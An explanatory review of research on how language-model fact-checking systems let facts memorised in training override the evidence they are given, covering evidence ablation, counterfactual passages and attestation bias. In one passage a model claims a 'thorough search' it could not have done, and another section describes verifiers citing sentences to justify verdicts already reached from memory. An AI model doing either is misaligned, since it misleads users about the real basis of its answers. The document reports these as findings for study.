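# Parametric knowledge overriding retrieved evidence in automated fact verification

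## How a claim verifier works and where memory enters

Automated fact verification uses a computer to check a written claim against relevant documents. A system that does this, called a claim verifier, takes a claim and some passages of text and returns a verdict, usually with an explanation or citations. Most current verifiers use a large language model, a program that learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. The model learns many facts during training, so it can often judge a claim without any documents. When it is given documents, its verdict may still come from those facts, even if its explanation cites the documents as the basis.

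### From claim to verdict

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, describe the standard design as two stages. A retrieval module searches a collection of documents for the passages most relevant to the claim, using either the claim itself or text that a model writes from it as the query. A second module uses those passages to label the claim as supported, refuted, or not enough information. Many systems also produce an explanation. Retrieval is the weaker stage in practice. When Usmanova and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with ones that human annotators had chosen, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points.

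*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) made the three labels standard. Its annotators wrote 185,445 claims by extracting and altering facts from Wikipedia, then labeled each claim against Wikipedia in a separate step. One claim, "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the ..." is labeled "supported" based on two sentences, both of which are needed. The first, from the article on the riots, places them in Los Angeles County, and the second, from the article on the county, identifies it as the most populous in the country.

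A FEVER label describes how a claim relates to its evidence, which is not quite the same as whether the claim is true. Thorne and colleagues advised labeling the claim "Shakira is Canadian" as "not enough information" when the evidence is a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships and annotators should keep their own world knowledge out of the decision. Designers of verifiers give language models a similar rule. A typical prompt, from *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), supplies five retrieved sentences and tells the model to use only those. But the instruction is just text in the input and doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

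### Parametric knowledge and the prior verdict

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) defines parametric knowledge as the knowledge that a model acquires in training and encodes in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This knowledge, or "memory" for short, doesn't cover events after the training cutoff, the date when the training data ends. A model with a 2024 cutoff has no knowledge of what happened in a 2025 election, but it may well have an outdated answer about who is in office.

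An experimenter can test what a model would answer from memory alone by giving it the claim without any evidence. This answer is the prior verdict. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, repeat the question several times and count a prior verdict as confident only if every run gives the same label. They treat confidence and correctness separately because a model that is consistently wrong about a claim may respond to good evidence differently from one whose answers vary.

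However, a correct prior verdict does not have to come from memory. On ClimateCheck, a dataset of climate claims from social media, the most accurate system that Usmanova and colleagues tested was a small model trained on the claims and their labels, without evidence. They suspect that the wording of the claims reveals the labels. A verdict guessed from wording looks the same in the output as one based on a recalled fact, so a high score without evidence is only an upper estimate of what a model remembers.

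A knowledge conflict arises when memory and evidence support different verdicts. Augenstein calls this context-memory conflict, as distinct from intra-memory conflict, in which the training data contained contradictory versions of a fact.

### What counts as an override

Write the verifier as a function f. Then f(c, e) is its verdict on claim c with evidence e, and f(c) is its prior verdict. Let v(c, e) stand for the verdict that the evidence calls for, meaning the one a careful annotator would reach under FEVER's rule. A knowledge conflict exists when f(c) differs from v(c, e). An override is a conflict that memory wins:

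f(c, e) = f(c) ≠ v(c, e)

The Rodney King claim shows how to look for an override. If the model remembers that Los Angeles County has the largest population, f(c) is "supported". The original evidence also supports the claim, so the output can't show whether the verifier used memory or evidence. Rewriting the sentence about the county so that it ranks second, which creates counterfactual evidence, would change the correct verdict to "refuted". Deleting the sentence, which is called evidence ablation, would change it to "not enough information". If the verifier still returns "supported" in either case, its output matches its memory instead of the evidence.

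A single wrong verdict that matches the verifier's prior verdict is weak evidence of an override. Two of the three labels are wrong for any claim, so a verifier that misread the evidence and erred at random would match its incorrect prior verdict half the time. Showing an override therefore requires rates over many claims.

### Four combinations of memory and evidence

So far "right" has meant right by the evidence. But retrieved pages can be mistaken, outdated or fabricated, and then the verdict they call for is false. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, worked this out for question answering, separating cases by whether the document is correct and whether the model's own answer is. Carried over to verdicts, the combinations are these:

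| Memory | Evidence | Do they conflict? | Effect of an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No | None is possible |
| Right | Wrong | Yes | Useful: the true verdict survives bad evidence |
| Wrong | Right | Yes | Harmful: the false verdict survives good evidence |
| Wrong | Wrong | Sometimes | No gain: the verdict is false either way |

With only "supported" and "refuted" available, two wrong sources must agree. A third label lets them differ and both still be wrong.

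In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) name two relevant errors. Prior bias is the probability that the model answers wrongly when the document is right and the model's prior answer is wrong. Context bias is the probability that it answers wrongly when the document is wrong and its prior answer is right. Wu and colleagues point out that a test needs both kinds of case, because a model that always ignored its documents would excel at a test of resistance to false ones. Similarly, a model that copied whatever it was given would excel where all the evidence is sound. According to Sun and colleagues, the standard fact-checking benchmarks pair claims with clean evidence.

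Memory also limits the accuracy any policy can achieve. Huang and colleagues note that a false document cannot help a model answer a question it would otherwise get wrong, so accuracy on questions with false documents cannot exceed accuracy from memory alone. If memory is right about 60 percent of questions and half the documents are false, the best possible overall accuracy is 80 percent. To reach it, the model would have to identify which documents to override. Useful and harmful overrides both replace the document's answer with the one from memory, and the formula for f does not distinguish between them.

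Incomplete evidence doesn't fit well into the table, because a passage can leave a claim unresolved without being false. If a verifier fills the gap from memory, its verdict may be factually correct but still break the rule that the annotators followed in the Shakira example. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every document contains an answer, but a verifier used in practice can't assume that.

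### When memory and evidence agree

If a verifier's memory and the evidence both support a claim, the verifier can return "supported" whether or not it used the evidence. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) therefore conclude in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* that accuracy alone cannot show whether a verifier depends on its evidence or recalls facts from training.

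A model's memory and the retrieved evidence probably agree in most cases. Augenstein's group built DRUID, a dataset that pairs claims with real-world passages, and found that knowledge conflicts are rarer in it than in datasets constructed to study them. Agreement is even more likely in FEVER, because its evidence comes from Wikipedia, which is commonly included in training data. A model could therefore score well on FEVER either by reading the evidence carefully or by remembering Wikipedia.

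### Three points of entry

A model's memory can affect a claim verifier when the model writes the search query, chooses the verdict, or writes the explanation. The override formula describes only the choice of verdict.

The explanation is a separate piece of text from the verdict, and systems produce it at different points. In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), justification and verdict belong to a single final stage. In *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), an entry to a shared task on writing fact-checking articles, the model receives the verdict first and then writes an explanation to support it. This is harmless because professional fact-checkers supplied the verdict. If the verdict came from a model's memory, the same procedure would be post-rationalization, in which a model answers first and attaches a source afterwards.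 Deng and colleagues removed the sentence a model had cited, and the model kept its verdict and cited another sentence, which is a failure of citation faithfulness.

Query writing is the least obvious place for memory to enter, because there is not yet any evidence to override. The clearest example is HerO, an open system that came second in a 2024 competition on AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims with evidence from the web. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *HerO at AVeriTeC*, found that a claim makes a better query if a language model first writes imaginary fact-checking articles about it. HerO generates eight of these articles and joins them to the claim for a keyword search that returns 10,000 sentences. It then reranks the sentences by their similarity to a query vector, a list of numbers representing the query's meaning. This vector is the unweighted average of nine vectors,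 one for the claim and eight for the articles, so eight-ninths of the weight in the reranking goes to text that the model wrote before it had any evidence.

In a later study of this technique, *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the generated articles contained a sentence that followed from the annotators' evidence. Across seven models and three datasets, they did for between 27.6 and 83.5 percent of claims, with the highest figure on FEVER. With GPT-4o-mini on FEVER, the search found 40 percent of the relevant documents in its top five results when the generated text had such a sentence, and 23.4 percent when it did not. Searching with the claim alone found 26.8 percent over all claims. This pattern suggests that model-written queries help most where the model already knows the answer, but the study does not establish that memorised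 text caused the gains, and the claims without a match may simply be harder.

In newer agentic systems, the verifier decides when to search again, so its memory can also affect how much evidence it retrieves. Usmanova and colleagues describe one such system, FIRE, which requests further searches depending on the verifier's confidence. If that confidence comes from memory, the search could end before contrary evidence is found.

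### Biased queries in HerO

Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, tested how far a slant at the query stage persists through the later stages of HerO. They ran the whole pipeline on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, over 500 AVeriTeC claims. AVeriTeC uses the label "not enough evidence" where FEVER uses "not enough information", and it has a fourth label for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence.

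In the first experiment, the model worked without retrieval. It wrote three questions about each claim, answered them from memory, and gave a verdict. It labelled 235 of the 500 claims, or 47 percent, "not enough evidence"; the full pipeline gave that label to 12. The two agreed on 31.2 percent of all claims. They agreed on 81.2 percent of the claims that the model refuted from memory, but fairly high agreement would be expected there because the pipeline refuted 66.8 percent of all claims.

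The 47 percent also does not measure how much the model failed to remember. When asked whether Sean Connery had written to Steve Jobs refusing to appear in an Apple commercial, the model answered that the story might be an unsubstantiated rumour or false, and then chose "not enough evidence". It also reported a "thorough search", although it had no way to search. Bakke and Heggelund interpret the result as caution, and contrast it with earlier work in which ChatGPT 3.5, also judging from memory, withheld a verdict on only 1 to 8 percent of claims.

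In their main experiment, Bakke and Heggelund restored retrieval and varied the instruction for the imaginary articles, telling the model to support the claim, refute it, or present both sides. The later steps stayed the same. The retrieved documents changed a good deal, and they put the share unique to each perspective at about 50 percent. They measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of documents two sets share divided by the number of distinct documents in both, and found values from 0.42 to 0.56. If two sets are equal in size, these values mean that each shares roughly 60 to 70 percent of its documents with the other, so the 50 percent figure describes the combined pool better than either set.

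Some of the difference came from refusals rather than slant. When told to support a claim such as "5G causes COVID-19", the model sometimes refused, and the refusal went into the query in place of an article. The model refused at least once for 94 of the 500 claims under the supporting prompt, compared with 2 claims under each of the other two prompts.

Yet the verdicts barely changed. The supporting prompt raised the share of "supported" verdicts by 4 percentage points and lowered the share of "refuted" verdicts by the same amount. Under the other prompts, no label's share changed by more than 0.8 points. Bakke and Heggelund conclude that the verdict stage is robust to variation in the evidence, perhaps because it selects a few key passages or because the different documents had similar content.

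That is reasonable as a statement about totals, but individual verdicts can change in ways that cancel out in the totals. The one claim they trace in full, a false story tying a US congressman to a hospice-fraud settlement, was labeled "conflicting evidence" under the supporting prompt, "refuted" under the refuting and balanced prompts, and "not enough evidence" in the unmodified system. The top-ranked passages were largely the same in all four runs.

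The stability also has another possible explanation, which they do not consider. The same model, with the same memory, chose the verdict in every run, so a verifier that relied on memory would also be stable. The low agreement with the memory-only verdicts counts somewhat against this, though the two set-ups used different prompts and the memory-only one withheld judgement far more often. The experiment cannot settle the matter, because the prompts changed which documents were retrieved without controlling which verdict those documents supported. If the old and new passages both supported "refuted", a verifier that followed its evidence should have returned "refuted" every time.

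## Verdicts when evidence is missing, irrelevant or removed

A direct way to test whether a verifier's verdict depends on the evidence it retrieves is to take that evidence away. Changing which documents it retrieves, as Bakke and Heggelund did, does not show this. If a verifier still returns "supported" or "refuted" when nothing in its input settles the claim, the verdict must come from somewhere else, such as memory or the wording of the claim. Researchers have withheld all the evidence, replaced it with a passage that does not settle the claim, and deleted the sentences that a verifier cited. Withholding everything is the weakest of these tests, because a model may behave differently when it has evidence.

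### Claims without evidence

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT, an early language model, to label FEVER claims without evidence. It got 61.7 percent right, while a classifier that always gave the same label would have got 33.3 percent. The leading system that read the evidence scored only about 8 points higher than BERT.

Schuster and colleagues traced most of this success to the way FEVER's annotators wrote false claims. They scored each short phrase w against each label l by local mutual information:

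LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

The score is high when a phrase is common and occurs mostly under one label. The top phrase for "refuted" was "did not". Refuted claims accounted for 83 percent of its occurrences in the training data and 90 percent in the development data. Annotators had often made a true claim false by negating it, so a classifier could do well by labeling negated claims as refuted.

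They also tried to estimate how much world knowledge contributed, using a simpler classifier because BERT had already learned from Wikipedia. The classifier reached 57.3 percent with word vectors learned from a large body of text and 54.1 percent with random vectors. They conjectured from this small difference that world knowledge was not the main cause. That was reasonable for the classifiers of 2019, but word vectors hold far less factual knowledge than a modern language model, so we can infer little about current verifiers from the estimate.

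Scores in tests like this depend a good deal on the number of labels. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa scored 61.5 percent from FEVER claims alone and 88.9 percent with evidence. Without the "not enough information" claims, it scored 79.1 and 92.2 percent. Most of the newer studies also leave that label out.

Large language models can take the test without any training on a dataset's labels, which removes the easiest way to learn its verbal cues. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, gave five open models claims from three datasets, first alone and then with the annotators' evidence. The models had to choose between "supported" and "refuted". Each cell shows accuracy on the claim alone, then with evidence:

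| Model | HOVER | FEVEROUS | Climate-FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 → 0.63 | 0.62 → 0.82 | 0.75 → 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 → 0.61 | 0.62 → 0.76 | 0.72 → 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.61 → 0.63 | 0.61 → 0.81 | 0.79 → 0.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 → 0.65 | 0.64 → 0.82 | 0.82 → 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.62 → 0.82 | 0.83 → 0.84 |

Bernardelle and colleagues conclude that the models can resolve a substantial portion of claims from memory, but the support for this is uneven. They balanced the labels in FEVEROUS, so guessing would score 0.50, and the models beat that by 11 to 14 points. In Climate-FEVER, the precision and recall they report imply that about 72 percent of the claims share one label. A model could therefore score 0.72 by always giving that label, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.72. Its macro-F1, which weights both labels equally, was 0.71, while a constant answer would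 get about 0.42, so the model was not repeating one label. Still, the best claim-only result on this dataset is only 11 points above a constant answer.

A forced choice also hides how a model answers when it lacks the relevant knowledge. On FEVEROUS, Llama-3.1-70B recognized 91 percent of the refuted claims without evidence but only 34 percent of the supported ones, so it must have labeled nearly four-fifths of a balanced set "refuted". Many of its correct refutations were probably defaults rather than recalled facts. *LLMpedia* (2026), which uses a language model to check facts against retrieved text, describes a similar tendency in naive judges, which treat evidence that doesn't mention something as refuting it unless an explicit rule prevents this. Llama-3.1-70B's "supported" verdicts look more like knowledge, since 78 percent of them were correct.

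### How memory inflates benchmark accuracy

Claim-only scores put a floor under the accuracy that a verifier reports. Suppose it uses the evidence correctly for a share r of the claims, and answers the others with the accuracy k that it has on claims alone. Its overall accuracy a is then

a = r + (1 − r)k, so r = (a − k) / (1 − k)

For Qwen3-32B on FEVEROUS, a is 0.82 and k is 0.64, so r is 0.50. The model could have reached 82 percent accuracy while using the evidence for only half the claims. For Llama-3.1-70B on Climate-FEVER, r is about 0.06. Either model may still have read the evidence every time, but Llama's accuracy gives little reason to think it did.

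How well a model can judge claims from memory depends heavily on the kind of claim. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, compared 18 methods on nine datasets. They report ROC-AUC instead of accuracy. ROC-AUC is the probability, given here as a percentage, that a method ranks a randomly chosen false claim as more likely to be false than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing scores 50. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, averaged 84.0 without retrieval. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 74.7 from memory and 77.7 when also given five search snippets per claim.

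The average gain of 3 points from retrieval comes entirely from two of the nine datasets. The snippets raised Llama's score from 62.9 to 74.4 on AVeriTeC and from 51.9 to 73.3 on X-Fact, a collection of fact-checked claims in 25 languages. On the other seven datasets they made no difference or lowered the score slightly. AVeriTeC and X-Fact are the only two with claims that people wrote. Templates or language models produced the claims in the other seven, which include statements such as "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland". Some of the X-Fact gain may reflect refusals, since models asked to judge from memory declined or gave similar non-answers for up to 58 percent of non-English inputs. GPT-4.1 shows the same pattern, though, scoring 99.5 on the city statements, 76.7 on AVeriTeC and 62.8 on X-Fact. Memory is therefore strongest on simple encyclopedic facts and much weaker on the claims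 that fact-checkers receive.

Vazhentsev and colleagues see parametric knowledge as a resource that retrieval-based systems leave largely unused. Their method, INTRA, trains a small classifier on a model's internal activations. With Llama-3.1-8B it averaged 77.7 without search, the same as the version with search snippets. That is a good reason to consult memory as a separate signal, but it doesn't help anyone tell whether a verdict presented as evidence-based came from the evidence.

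The usual check for contamination looks for benchmark text in the training data, but *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) argues that broad pretraining can cover the facts a benchmark asks for even when the benchmark itself was never in the data. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) proposes a check based on content. A model writes from memory a fact-checking article about a claim, and GPT-4o-mini extracts the evidence from that article and from the one that human fact-checkers published. The claim's contamination score depends on how well the model's evidence matches the published evidence.

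On some tasks, a model's memory is of little help. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) tested whether Qwen3-30B-A3B had already memorized the facts behind its claims. The model had to predict a hidden value and correctly judge the corresponding true claim, and it did both for 0.4 percent of the claims. Because the test required the exact value, it could miss approximate knowledge sufficient for a verdict, but memory can hardly explain much of that system's performance. Short-video verification gives a similar result. In *MiniVer-V* (2026), removing the evidence retrieved from the web lowered macro-F1 from 0.469 to 0.273, while removing the video's frames and transcript made no significant difference.

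### Premises changed at random

A model given no documents can only rely on memory or guess. A more informative test is to supply a passage that doesn't support the claim and see whether the model detects this. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li et al., 2023) reports such a test for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis). Claim verification is nearly the same task, with the evidence as premise and the claim as hypothesis.

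McKenna and colleagues' main dataset, Levy/Holt, contains pairs such as "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and "George Bush is a politician from Texas", where the first sentence entails the second. They kept the names in each premise but replaced the predicate, the part that states how they are related, with a random one that could grammatically take the same kinds of names. The premise about Bush became "George Bush resided in Texas", which doesn't entail that he is a politician. They counted every "entails" answer on the altered pairs as wrong. The altered premises resemble a common retrieval failure, in which a passage mentions the right people and places but doesn't settle the claim.

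Separately, they asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown, which in effect asked for its prior verdict. They called a hypothesis attested if the model said it was true. Attestation bias is a model's tendency to say that a premise entails a hypothesis, regardless of the premise, because it takes the hypothesis to be attested in its training text.

GPT-3.5 wrongly affirmed 41.3 percent of the altered pairs when it classified the hypothesis as attested and 18.8 percent when it did not, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA-65B and 2.0 for PaLM-540B. Both had received only pretraining, so later training to follow instructions did not create the bias. GPT-3.5 also showed a gap on the original pairs, 77.6 against 63.6 percent. The altered pairs measure the bias more clearly, because half of the original pairs are genuine entailments, for which an affirmative answer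 is correct.

McKenna and colleagues inspected the altered pairs by hand and found that 9.6 percent were actually entailments and another 3.8 percent were undecidable. Errors at this rate could produce the gap only if they fell mostly on attested hypotheses.

Memory did not fully determine the answers. GPT-3.5 declined to affirm 58.7 percent of the altered pairs whose hypothesis it judged true, and it affirmed 18.8 percent of those whose hypothesis it did not judge true. McKenna and colleagues identify one other cause of false affirmations. Models tend to answer "entails" when the premise's wording is rarer in ordinary text than the hypothesis's, because specific terms are usually rarer than general ones and specific statements often entail general ones. With the names masked, which largely blocks recall of particular facts, this tendency made false affirmations 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely.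 A mistaken "supported" verdict can therefore come from word frequency as well as from a remembered fact.

Names seem to trigger recall. In another experiment, McKenna and colleagues changed only the names in each pair, which did not affect whether the inference held. GPT-3.5 found 92.3 percent of the true entailments with the original names, 75.7 percent with placeholders such as "location X", 66.5 percent with rare names and 55.3 percent with common ones. A verifier may therefore look better at reading evidence when the claim is about something it has memorized, and worse when the claim combines common names in unfamiliar ways.

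Instructing GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true hardly helped. It still wrongly affirmed 39.0 percent of the altered pairs with attested hypotheses and 17.6 percent of the others. Both rates fell slightly, and the ratio between them stayed at 2.2.

Attestation bias had a large effect on overall performance in McKenna and colleagues' tests. They divided the original pairs by whether relying on the model's memory would give the correct answer, and rescaled the area under the precision-recall curve so that 0 means chance and 100 means perfect. GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 where memory favoured the correct answer and 10.8 where it favoured the wrong one. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes use of the bias by having a model rewrite a premise as a set of attested alternatives, then combining the model's answers about them. *Neutralizing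 Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) still describes the bias as a source of error, and uses fine-tuning on counterfactual data to reduce it. Neither paper tests a model released in 2026, so the size of the bias in current models is unknown.

Irrelevant text does not always push a model back towards memory. Bernardelle and colleagues also buried the correct evidence in filler from the Wikipedia article on llamas. Qwen3-8B scored 0.79 on Climate-FEVER from the claim alone, but only 0.33 when the evidence was placed four-fifths of the way through a prompt of about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Always giving the rarer label would have scored close to that, at 0.28. A model that fell back on memory whenever it lost track of the evidence should have stayed near 0.79.

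### Deleting the sentences a verifier cites

Deng and colleagues' Fact-Ablated Evaluation tracks the verdict on each claim as its evidence is removed. The verifier receives a claim and a set of sentences S⁰, and returns a verdict along with the sentences it relied on, E⁰. The experimenters delete those sentences, which leaves S¹ = S⁰ \ E⁰, and ask for a new verdict and the sentences behind it. They repeat this for four rounds after the initial verdict.

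They use only claims that annotators marked as supported or refuted. Once the evidence has gone, the verifier should change its verdict to "not enough information". Let a₀ be its accuracy at the start and aᵣ its accuracy after r rounds of deletion, both measured against the original labels. After a deletion, high accuracy is therefore a bad sign, because the verifier is still giving a verdict that its text should no longer justify. Deng and colleagues divide each later accuracy by the first, gᵣ = aᵣ / a₀, and define three scores:

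- Immediate Sensitivity: IS = 1 − g₁
- End-State Retention: ER = 1 − g₄
- Ideal Offset: IO = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄) / 4

All three are percentages, and higher is better for each. The name "End-State Retention" is confusing because a high score means the verifier has retained very little.

Llama-3.1-8B labeled 83.08 percent of FEVER claims correctly when it had all the evidence. Its Immediate Sensitivity of 43.79 means that it kept 56.21 percent of that accuracy after losing the sentences it first cited, so a₁ = 0.5621 × 83.08 = 46.7 percent. Its End-State Retention of 67.85 puts its accuracy after four rounds of deletion at a₄ = 0.3215 × 83.08 = 26.7 percent. Its Ideal Offset of 62.83 means that accuracy averaged 37.2 percent over the four rounds, so the two middle rounds must have averaged about 37.6 percent.

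Ideal Offset is a flawed basis for comparing models because it uses raw accuracy, which lets a model score better by starting out less accurate. On Climate-FEVER, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started at 48.6 percent accuracy and GPT-4o-mini at 65.5 percent. Gemini has the better Ideal Offset, 94.12 against 92.80. But over the four rounds, Gemini kept an average of about 12 percent of its initial accuracy and GPT-4o-mini about 11 percent, so GPT-4o-mini ranks higher by that measure.

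The other two scores don't have this problem. Subtracting each from 100 gives the percentage of initial accuracy that remained, shown here after one deletion and then after four:

| Model | FEVER | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | Check-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 → 32 | 52 → 7 | 63 → 27 | 55 → 7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40 → 17 | 38 → 3 | 45 → 18 | 47 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45 → 22 | 37 → 1 | 25 → 3 | 34 → 3 |
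| Qwen-2.5-32B | 33 → 5 | 26 → 0 | 20 → 0 | 31 → 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25 → 2 | 24 → 2 | 26 → 3 | 29 → 4 |

SciFact pairs scientific claims with research abstracts, and Check-COVID does much the same for claims about COVID-19. The models are off-the-shelf versions from 2024 and 2025. Deng and colleagues also train verifiers to abstain when evidence is missing, and these verifiers immediately lose nearly all their accuracy on FEVER.

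### Memory or leftover evidence

Deng and colleagues' conclusion that off-the-shelf models "rely more on their parametric knowledge than on the evidence provided" is stronger than their results support. If the models drew most of their verdicts from memory, most verdicts should survive the deletions. Only Llama-3.1-8B kept more than half of its accuracy after the first round. After the fourth, 15 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset had kept less than a tenth of their accuracy, and none had kept more than 32 percent.

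When the models gave up a verdict, they nearly always changed it to "not enough information", as they should have. Switching at random between "supported" and "refuted" would have lowered accuracy just as much, but such reversals were rare. The highest rate was 2.98 percent, for Llama-3.1-8B on SciFact.

The claim-only test gives another reason to doubt the conclusion. Bernardelle and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, when forced to choose between two labels, labeled 72 percent of Climate-FEVER claims correctly with no evidence. In the ablation test, where it could also abstain, the same model was correct about 19 percent of the time after four deletions. The prompts differed, and many of the correct labels in the claim-only test were surely guesses. Still, the gap suggests that a model can often label a claim correctly without evidence but will abstain, if allowed to, when the text gives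 no support.

The verdicts that survived are not all overrides either. FEVER's annotators marked enough sentences to justify each label, but not every sentence that would justify it. A Wikipedia article may state a fact in its opening line and again further down, so a verifier that loses the first statement can correctly cite the second. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents a perfect separation of reading from recall.

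The method also deletes only what the verifier cites, and verifiers cite incompletely. On FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B cited 69.4 percent of the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence. The rest stayed in the text for the next round, where they could legitimately support the same verdict. Incomplete citation cannot explain the differences between models, because Gemini cited slightly fewer of the marked sentences (66.7 percent) and still lost three-quarters of its accuracy after one deletion. But it does make Immediate Sensitivity a doubtful measure of memory. Later rounds are more informative because the verifier has had several chances to cite evidence it missed earlier, and that evidence is deleted once cited.

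A verifier could also score higher by abstaining readily in general. Because the test includes no claims originally labeled "not enough information", it penalizes excessive abstention only through lower initial accuracy. Gemini and Qwen-2.5-32B abandoned their verdicts most completely on FEVER and Climate-FEVER, and were initially the least accurate of the four main models on Climate-FEVER, at 48.6 and 51.7 percent respectively. Deng and colleagues interpret the pattern as a trade-off between accuracy and dependence on evidence. It may instead reflect how readily each model labels evidence insufficient, whether or not it is.

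The case for memory is strongest when a verdict persists after any plausible support has been removed. Llama-3.1-8B still judged 27 percent of FEVER claims correctly after four rounds of deletion. Deng and colleagues found that with further deletion, verifiers often cited sentence numbers that did not exist, so those citations could not have supported the verdicts. Even then, a verdict could come from a remembered fact or from a cue in the claim's wording, such as the negations Schuster and colleagues found in FEVER. Separating the two would require the model's prior verdict on each claim, a version of the claim reworded to remove the cues, and a check that the remaining sentences contain nothing relevant. Fact-Ablated Evaluation reports none of these for individual claims, so its survival rates are better read as upper limits on how often memory kept a verdict correct after the evidence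 was removed.

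## Verdicts when evidence is replaced by its opposite

Replacing evidence with text that supports the opposite verdict tests whether a verifier will reverse its verdict, whereas deleting evidence tests whether it will withdraw the verdict. Leftover evidence is less of a problem with replacement, because no remaining sentence can justify the old verdict if all the relevant text now contradicts it. Replacement also works on verifiers that have only two labels and cannot abstain. However, the method used to produce the counterfactual evidence has a large effect on how resistant a model appears to changing its verdict.

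### Swapping names in a passage

The method comes from question answering, in which a model reads a passage and answers a question about it. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, started with a question q, its answer a and a passage c that contains the answer. They replaced every mention of a with another name a′, which produced a passage c′ supporting the new answer:

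(q, a, c) → (q, a′, c′)

One question is whom the US fought in World War I. In the original passage, the US declares war on Germany in April 1917, and the altered passage replaces Germany with Taiwan. A model that relies on the passage should answer "Taiwan", so answering "Germany" suggests that it relied on memory.

In the main version of the test, the replacement answer came from another question in the dataset and had the same type as the original, such as a person, a date or a place. Longpre and colleagues also tried three variations. The first varied how famous the replacement was, measured by Wikipedia page views, to see whether fame affected the model's answer. The second used an alias, such as Simon Peter for Saint Peter, which changes the wording without creating a conflict. The third used a replacement of the wrong type, such as the United Nations for Saint Peter as guardian of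 the gates of heaven, which gave a model good reason to doubt the passage.

They trained T5, a text-generating model, on a set of question-and-answer pairs called Natural Questions, with one retrieved passage for each question. They then kept the questions that T5 answered correctly from the original passage, and gave it the altered one. If p_o is the share of its answers that match the original and p_s the share that match the substitute, the memorization ratio is

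M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

The ratio was 29.5 percent on questions from the training set and 27.1 percent on new questions whose answers had appeared in training. It was only 1.5 percent on new questions whose answers had not appeared in training. Most of the memory that the test detected in this model seems to have come from training on the question set rather than from general pretraining.

The ratio leaves out the many answers that match neither name. T5 rarely gave the substitute in more than half of cases, and it gave the original in up to about a fifth. When asked what "El Pollo Loco" means and given a passage altered to make the answer "Chile", it replied "the oiled bird". Even the harmless alias swaps produced answers matching neither name at least 15 percent of the time, so some of the disruption comes from the editing rather than from a conflict.

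*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes that a low ratio is also ambiguous, since it can mean either that the model followed the passage or that it never knew the original answer. Longpre and colleagues' filter does not distinguish these cases, because a model can answer correctly from the original passage without already knowing the answer.

Not all systems of the time relied heavily on memory. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports ratios below 3.6 percent on the question set Natural Questions and 8.5 percent on another, TriviaQA, for a model trained with several passages per question.

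### Why fluent passages give the opposite result

Swapping a name can make a passage contradict itself. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about Washington, D.C. that, after the swap, describes London as the US capital and home of the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." even though it was instructed to use the passage. Most of the sentence still points to Washington, so the answer doesn't necessarily show that ChatGPT ignored the passage. T5 had shown a similar tendency, returning to the original answer at least 83 percent of the time when Longpre and colleagues replaced a number or date with a name.

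Xie and colleagues therefore had a model write the contrary evidence from scratch. They first asked the tested model a question without giving it documents, and recorded its answer and a background passage in its own words. They then picked a contrary answer and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it. A separate inference model checked that each passage supported its answer. Finally, they showed the tested model its own background passage and dropped the question if its answer changed, reasoning that such an answer was not a firm memory. On PopQA, a set of questions about named entities, this step removed 2.3 to 16.6 percent of questions, depending on the model.

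This procedure established what each model would have answered from memory, which Longpre and colleagues' test did not. The models then chose among the memory answer, the contrary answer and "uncertain".

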